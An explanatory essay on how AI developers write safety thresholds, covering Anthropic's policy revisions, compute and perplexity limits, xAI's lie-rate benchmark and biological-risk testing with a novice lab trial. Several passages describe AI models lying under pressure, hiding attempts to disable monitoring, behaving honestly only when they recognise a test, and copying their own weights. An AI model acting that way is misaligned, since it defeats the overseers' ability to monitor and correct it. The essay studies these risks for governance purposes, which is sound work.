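# Why AI safety thresholds are hard to write in advance, and what it costs a developer to get them wrong

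## Safety frameworks, thresholds and what developers promise

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that sets out how a company will look for severe risks from its most capable AI models, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The frameworks cover extreme risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or speeding up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Developers deal with more ordinary harms in other policies.

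Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have one. In the voluntary versions, the developer writes the rules, interprets them and can amend them, so an outsider who wants to hold the company to its commitments has little to rely on except the wording.

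That wording has to cover models that do not exist yet. In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version. Less than three years later, they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out long tasks on their own.

### One commitment, step by step

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place or hold the model back. The commitment on biological and chemical weapons illustrates this structure.

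The threat is that a capable model might supply specialist knowledge to someone who wants to cause mass casualties but has only a general scientific education. That person might get the model's help through the ordinary product. A thief might also copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and run it without restrictions.

A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets it where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This definition describes what a person could achieve with the model's help and doesn't include a test score.

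The developer then has to evaluate whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Quick tests probe the model's knowledge of biology, while slower ones include wet-lab trials, which involve real laboratory work. Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation, because a determined wrongdoer would do the same. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company named its tests in advance until October 2024. After that, it had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold, using the best tests available at the time.

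Once a model reaches the threshold, or the company can no longer rule out that it has, the required safeguards apply. For this threat they are the measures Anthropic calls ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, described its plans for them in October 2024:

- access controls that vary with the customer and the use;
- classifiers, separate machine-learning models that read requests and answers in real time and filter out dangerous material;
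- slower monitoring, in which a simple model might skim the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one;
- a procedure for patching new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

The planned security measures included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The last part is delaying a model if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Without this part, a company can let the rest of the plan slip when a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic withdrew the general promise in February 2026, but still committed to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for this threat.

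### Four terms that people often confuse

Discussions of these policies use "threshold" loosely, and the developers do it too.

A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do. The likelihood of harm also depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face. A model could be well past the weapons threshold and cause no harm if its safeguards worked.

A *risk threshold* is a tolerated probability of harm. For example, a hypothetical rule might require the chance of a model contributing to a mass-casualty attack to stay below one in 10,000 a year. To apply such a rule, the developer would have to go well beyond testing the model and estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model improved their odds, and how often the safeguards would fail. Anthropic's older promise to keep risk below "acceptable levels" has the form of a risk threshold but gives no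 number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the point at which AI greatly accelerates AI research a "risk threshold" in one sentence and a "capability threshold" in the next. It is a capability threshold by the definitions used here.

A *compute trigger* is an amount of training computation that prompts a developer to act. Developers like it because they know how much computation they have used without testing the model. It is a poor guide to danger, so Anthropic used it only to decide when to test. From October 2024 the company was to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or six months' worth of improvements to a model since its main training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a developer uses three times the computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective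 compute rises ninefold, which passes the fourfold trigger.

The earlier time limit was three months, and Anthropic reported missing it once, by three days. The company said it had used the delay to improve the tests, and that the short interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The rule was exact enough to make a three-day breach visible, but Anthropic concluded within about a year that three months was the wrong limit.

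A *safeguard standard* describes how a model is protected. Examples are ASL-3 and Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against the theft of model weights by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's first policy used "ASL" for both the model and its protection. Version 2.0 kept "ASL" for the safeguards and introduced "capability threshold" as a separate term, so that the policy could require specific protections for a single dangerous ability.

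In a complete policy, the compute trigger starts the testing, and the developer compares the results with the capability threshold. If the model crosses it, the safeguard standard applies. Whether that standard is strict enough depends on how much risk the developer, or the public, will tolerate, and most of that judgement has not been written down.

### What the first frameworks were for

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), made the general case for such policies in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published its own. METR argued in part that a conditional promise could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. It would give those who expected catastrophe a way to slow or stop development, while requiring little of those who thought the worry premature, since the burdensome measures would apply only if the dangerous abilities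 appeared. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a testing ground for later standards and regulation.

In February 2026, while replacing much of the policy, Anthropic restated its original hopes for it with hindsight. One hope was that the policy would be a forcing function, a public requirement that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. If the company couldn't launch a model without a certain safeguard, the safeguard would get staff and money. Anthropic says this worked, and cites the classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 standard. That is the company's judgement of its own conduct, though the classifiers do exist and the policy called for them.

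Anthropic also hoped that other companies would imitate it. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards and their policies become industry standards or feed into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within the following year. This shows that frameworks have spread, but not whether the later ones are as demanding as the first, which is harder to establish.

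Anthropic's most ambitious hope was for agreement about risk. It expected that a model crossing an important threshold would influence other developers and governments. The company would put its own safeguards in place, then share its evidence with them and urge them to act as well. It was counting on this for the most advanced models, because it already suspected that no single company could provide some protections, such as making a model robust against misuse by a hostile state. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. Anthropic now says that this agreement mostly did not happen.

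All of these hopes depend on how the thresholds are worded. Engineers cannot work towards a requirement unless they can tell what it is, and a legislature gains little by copying a vague one. Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold will persuade a rival or a minister only if they accept where the threshold is set.

### From one company's policy to a common promise

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI safety summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would stay within them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies were to publish their frameworks in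 time for the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The Seoul text is voluntary and lets each company choose its threshold, which it may define by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or in other ways. Under the text, people should still be able to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. Much of the difficulty described in the following sections comes from trying to meet this condition.

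The table lists Anthropic's versions up to July 2026, with the main versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between 2023 and 2025.

| Date | Framework | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Detailed safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3; ASL-4 and above largely undefined |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | Risk categories graded from low to critical |
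| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 1 | Thresholds under the name "critical capability levels" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Capability thresholds separated from required safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Recommended security levels for the thresholds |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
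| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Grades reduced to two thresholds, High and Critical |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must guard against |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Complete rewrite; company plans separated from recommendations to the industry; regular public Risk Reports |
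| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on the scope and redaction of Risk Reports |

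Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and five of its nine versions date from 2026. Version 2.2 amended a footnote, while version 3.0 replaced the structure of the whole document. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, says in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that the company is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

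In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic conceded that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also conceded that, with looser wording, one party's idea of a sound risk assessment may be very different from another's.

A developer that writes a precise threshold years in advance gives outsiders something they can check, but it may well set the threshold too high or too low, and changing it later gives people less reason to believe the developer's other promises. A vague threshold will seldom need correcting, but nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the developer has kept its word.

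## What makes a threshold concrete, and how a precise number can mislead

A threshold is concrete when two informed outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has crossed it. For that, the developer has to name the quantity it is measuring and fix the test, the number of attempts the model gets, the tools it may use and who marks the answers. Someone outside the company also has to be able to repeat the measurement.

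Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is weak on each count. "Significantly help" could mean doubling someone's chance of success or multiplying it by ten. The company chooses its tests as it goes, biological tests often give ambiguous results, and few outsiders could run their own wet-lab trial. By contrast, anyone could check the company's old limit of three months between assessments by comparing dates.

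A threshold can contain a number and still not be concrete. If the limit is a yearly risk of one in 10,000, one expert might put a given model's risk at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, and nobody could show which was right. A threshold such as "The model copied its own weights to an outside server during a test, without human help" has no number but is concrete, because the event either happened or didn't.

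### The case for precision

By the time a company finds out what a new model can do, it has paid for the training and probably has a launch date in mind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies then have strong incentives to decide that the risk they have found is acceptable. Setting the acceptable level beforehand leaves less room for this motivated reasoning. But a company that can't move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Fixing the method of measurement in advance also makes it harder to understate the risk.

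Precision also lets outsiders, such as journalists and regulators, compare a published score with a published limit without relying on the company's interpretation.

A precise requirement is also better at making a developer act. A security team can plan and budget for a rule that two people must approve every export of a model's weights. If the rule only requires "appropriate" security, the team has little to plan around, and when money is short, another team can always argue that the existing measures are appropriate.

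### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between exact commands, which they call rules, and looser ones, which they call standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a law against driving dangerously fast is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as an economic problem. In his analysis, lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts work out what a standard requires afterwards.

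Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the answer in advance. Standards take more work to use. A driver has to guess what a court would consider dangerous, and the court then has to decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

Rules are therefore worth the extra work when cases are frequent and alike. As a simplified example, suppose a rule takes 90 more days of expert work to write than a standard, but saves five days each time someone applies it. The rule saves work overall if people apply it more than 18 times, which happens almost immediately with a speed limit.

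A frontier threshold may never be used often enough to justify the cost of writing it as a detailed rule. A developer assesses a handful of major models a year, and each may have abilities its predecessors lacked. Anthropic has revised its policy so often that a detailed rule might cover only a few models before the company rewrote it. If cost were the only consideration, developers should write standards instead of detailed rules.

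However, the legal comparison assumes an independent court. A judge has no stake in whether a particular driver was going too fast, and other drivers gradually learn from published judgments what the standard means. An AI developer interprets its own standard after seeing the test results, and it has an incentive to be lenient because a strict reading may prevent a launch.

This is a good reason to prefer rules while developers judge themselves, even if the rules take a lot of work to write and need rewriting. The reason is weaker if a regulator or an outside auditor decides, because a standard is then much less open to self-serving interpretation.

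Kaplow also separates when a rule is set from how detailed it is. A developer could fix a threshold in advance and still write a long rule that combines many tests instead of a single crude number. The longer rule would probably fit the danger better, but it would certainly take more work. Simple rules, which include most of the numerical thresholds that governments and AI companies have tried so far, tend to catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

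### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In 2023, a critic who worked on technical standards for AI objected that the first frameworks were too vague to count as risk management. In other dangerous industries, a company decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will tolerate, then has to show that its risk is below that level. The AI developers had skipped this step and started with capabilities. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that would enable most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. The critic asked whether a model that enabled only a tenth of them would be acceptable. Nobody can answer without knowing how much risk the developer is willing to accept.

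Other industries do have such figures. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds refer directly to harm, so a company can't satisfy them by controlling some harmless ability. A company can also measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and see whether it is tolerating far more of one than the other. Capability thresholds may hide such differences. In 2024, when Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies seemed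 to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because there may be few attackers or society may have good defences.

Nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model then adds 0.04 expected attacks a year, or one every 25 years. But the number of groups is a guess. If there is only one, the model adds an attack every 250 years, and if there are 100, it adds one every two and a half years. The estimate varies a hundredfold across these guesses, and the figures for the model's effect are also uncertain.

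The critic replied that nuclear engineers once faced the same problem. Serious accidents were too rare to show how often plants would fail, and the industry learned to estimate the risk by trying. That is a fair argument for starting to estimate AI risk now, but it doesn't make today's estimates good enough for deciding whether a company may release a model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company should first decide how much risk it will accept. This limit is its risk threshold. It should then map how a model could lead to harm and work out which abilities would push the risk past the limit. The company should use those abilities as its capability thresholds and base its decisions mainly on them. The risk threshold should be a secondary consideration, though it could carry more weight if risk estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy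 to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears most of the harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself.

This seems the most sensible arrangement for now, but outsiders can check it only if the company publishes its reasoning. Because Anthropic put no number on its "acceptable levels" of risk, an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, but couldn't tell whether the threshold was set at the right level.

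### Training compute

Governments set thresholds using something easier to count, the number of operations used to train a model. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to notify the government before they built a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected its weights and the results of their safety tests. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers above it must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

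The number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger. More computation has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Koessler and colleagues call computation a "very imperfect proxy" for this reason. The two governments had similar dangers in mind but chose figures that differ by a factor of ten, and the EU attached the heavier duties to the lower figure. If either government had known where the danger began, it would presumably have made its duties heavier as computation increased.

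DeepSeek's V3 shows how poorly training computation can track a model's ability. The Chinese company released the model in December 2024 and published enough detail for outsiders to estimate the computation used. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU figure and a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models of the day. Better methods had reduced the computation needed to reach the same ability. The measure can also fail in the other direction, since a developer can use a great deal of computation to train a mediocre model.

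Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a developer used, because few leading companies publish the figures that DeepSeek published. But compute is the only measure here that the developer can predict before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out models for a closer look, which is mainly how the American order and the EU Act used it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's duties began to apply that August, and the European Commission can change the figure.

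### The benchmark thresholds of xAI and Magic

Some companies have used scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as thresholds. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI set a rule that it could release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

MASK first asks the model a question in neutral terms to find out what it believes. It then pressures the model to give a different answer, for example by casting it as a publicist for a company with something to hide. The model has lied if this answer contradicts the belief it expressed earlier. xAI used the score as a proxy for the risk of people losing control of a model, since a model that deceives its developers is harder to supervise.

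This threshold is excellent in form. xAI named the quantity and the test, and many of the questions are public, so anyone with access to the model can try to repeat the result. But a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for one version of its successor, Grok 4.1, so the rate moved closer to the limit without crossing it.

An average also doesn't show what the lies are about. A model that is nearly always truthful but conceals an attempt to disable its monitoring is more worrying than one that plays a dishonest publicist because its instructions call for it, yet the more worrying model would score far better on MASK. A model that could recognise the test might also behave honestly during it.

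Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, used a benchmark more modestly in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. If one of its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, Magic would put a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities in place before developing the model much further. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and its maintainers keep adding new ones that models can't have memorised. This makes it a better test, but the same model can score differently on problems from different months, so a limit of 50% also needs a date range.

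Magic was using programming skill as a proxy for general ability, including abilities that have little to do with programming. Six months later, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored about 66% on the benchmark. The score showed that R1 was good at contest problems but was little help in judging whether the model could help someone work with a pathogen.

Magic's proxy was at least as crude as xAI's, but its crudeness mattered less. If a model crossed 50% and proved harmless, Magic would have wasted some effort on testing. Under xAI's rule, a score below the limit counted towards permission to release the model, so a misleading result could lead to the release of a dangerous one. A developer therefore needs a much better number to decide when a model is safe enough than to decide when to start testing.

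### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should agree on a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and stay within it until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its product is the base model. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

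perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the passage a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

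OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 in this example. Lower values are better. The table shows the values Pachocki singled out and, assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
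| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

Perplexity serves as a proxy for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, a danger that most thresholds miss. Pachocki points out that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has kept tracking perplexity. If new abilities keep appearing as prediction improves, developers could agree to stop at a certain perplexity score without guessing what those abilities will be. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations does not capture. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally and quoted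 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for thresholds than compute.

The weakness is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will come with which score. Pachocki says so, and he can't name the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz accepts his account of the sudden improvement in mathematics but doubts that it proves much about perplexity, because many other things were improving at the same time.

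Text is also predictable only up to a limit, and nobody knows where that limit lies. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach the limit, so a small mistake in placing the threshold could matter a great deal.

#### Comparing one laboratory with another

Developers can share a limit only if their scores are comparable. Perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one laboratory's system divides a passage into 250 tokens and another's divides it into 200. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, whose negative logarithm is 200. The first model scores 200/250, or 0.80, and the second scores 200/200, or 1.00. The models predict the passage equally well, but the gap between their scores is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the best model in Pachocki's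 account.

A developer could improve its score just by changing its token vocabulary, as John Lambert's notes, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, show. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not account for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, according to Mowshowitz. In the example, both models would then score 0.29 bits per byte. This solves the token problem, but the laboratories would still need a common text. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* in the Hindustan Times. A rival that trained on less code of that sort would probably score worse, whatever its model's other abilities.

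With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could compare the models directly because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to the test set, which Suleyman called a special case. Other outsiders have neither the code nor OpenAI's base models. OpenAI could publish the code, but other developers might then train on it, deliberately or not, and their scores would mean little.

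#### Abilities gained after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train models to solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A perplexity test doesn't let the model reason this way, because it scores only the probability that the base model gives to each next token. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

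Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In between, OpenAI moved to reasoning models, and nearly all its progress came from training after the base model was complete. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all the improvements that separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers who warn that a low perplexity score, which shows that a model predicts text well, doesn't prove that the model is accurate. Pachocki answers most of these objections by proposing to combine perplexity with "other measurements". That is reasonable, but those measurements would have to cover everything that perplexity misses, including the gains from reasoning, and he hasn't specified them.

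#### A limit without a number

Pachocki expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't propose that range as a limit. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* confirms that he didn't name a first limit or a date for one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. They thought permission to go beyond the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They gave no number either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they also left open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.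 In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had a similar gap. It suggested that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, but didn't give the level. The 2026 proposal is more useful because OpenAI has now chosen a quantity and published its own scores at some commercial cost. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but hasn't offered a concrete alternative.

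For an if-then commitment, developers would still have to agree on the score at which they must stop and on what would allow them to continue. For the second, Pachocki gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble), but he hasn't defined how well it would have to work.

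## Why dangerous capability is hard to define and measure

Testers can't find out whether a model is dangerous by letting a biology undergraduate try to build a weapon with it, so they have to break the danger into parts they can study safely, then judge the overall danger from the results. Biology is the best-documented case, because Anthropic has published much of its reasoning about whether its Claude models have crossed its biological weapons thresholds.

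### The steps between a model and a weapon

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose an agent, obtain or make it, produce enough of it and get it to spread. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes this kind of work as demanding, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. A model can help directly with the reading and planning, but the laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising rather than from a text.

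Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of managing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of managing the last. The novice's chance of managing all five is about one in 800. A model that makes the first four steps certain raises that chance to 2%. A second model that does the same, but also raises the chance of managing the last step to 20%, makes the whole attack succeed 20% of the time. A test of only the first four steps would give both models the same score, although the attack is ten times as likely to succeed with the second.

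Anthropic's automated tests leave gaps of this sort. It ran three kinds on Opus 4.8 for known biological agents. The first gave the model long tasks in acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus, and the second used virology questions that included images. The third tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that would get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. All three are done on a computer, and Anthropic concedes that laboratory skill, practical constraints and the difficulty of getting materials are still hard to quantify.

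The word "help" also needs a point of comparison. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the wording of October 2024, which compared what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had money, up to a year and no initial expertise. A fixed baseline is sensible, because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small increase every time and never notice the total. But testers can't give a control group the internet of 2023, so they can only give it today's internet with AI tools blocked.

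A developer may also be wrong about which abilities are dangerous. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic changed that threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer believed that the level of ability it had first chosen called for ASL-3 safeguards.

### Tests that models soon pass

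The quickest tests mostly measure knowledge, which language models have a lot of. On the virology questions, experts averaged 22% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. On the two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other, while Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, scored above 0.80 on both.

High scores like these make it hard to argue that a model is harmless, but they don't show that a novice could use its answers in a laboratory. Once every new model passes, the test no longer helps distinguish between them.

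Developers can write harder tests, but they can't specify them years ahead. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one. Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin at the same time. Its first policy had called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between a model and the threshold, so that the company would have warning before a model reached it, but the company found that it couldn't predict this gap with any confidence.

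Low scores can mislead too, because testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

The same doubt came up two years later over Claude Mythos 5.1. In one test, the model had to work out from a few measurements how RNA sequences behave, then design better sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at a sister model's price. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with a larger allowance.

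### Ruling danger out without establishing it

An imperfect test can still be useful. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 10% are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 33% chance of being dangerous. Of the 730 models the test doesn't flag, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%. A developer can use a clean result to argue that a model is probably safe, but a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

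Now suppose that models improve until the test flags all the dangerous ones and 95% of the safe ones. It then flags 955 models, of which 100, or 10.5%, are dangerous. That is hardly more than the 10% the developer started with, so the test now provides almost no information.

Anthropic faced the first of these situations in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It described the decision as precautionary. The model had done well enough in tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, though the company had not shown that it would.

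In practice, the company applied the safeguards when it could no longer argue that the risk was low. This is a good rule if the safeguards are fairly cheap, and Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost. In the example, a developer following this rule would apply safeguards unnecessarily to 180 safe models in order to catch 90 dangerous ones. The rule would be much harder to defend if each flag meant stopping development for a year.

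In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic could act on its own doubts, but it had little evidence to persuade the governments and competitors it had hoped to influence. A company that announces "we can't be sure this model is safe" is asking its rivals to make large sacrifices based on a warning that, in the example, is wrong two times out of three.

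### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial to resolve the ambiguity, but said the results were still ambiguous. It didn't name the trial. The most likely candidate, though unconfirmed, is the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared six days before Anthropic's announcement. One of that trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

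Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

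The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They first practised measuring liquids. The three core tasks followed, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the final task, they measured RNA. The organisers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

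Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, the group with models succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It did no better at assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

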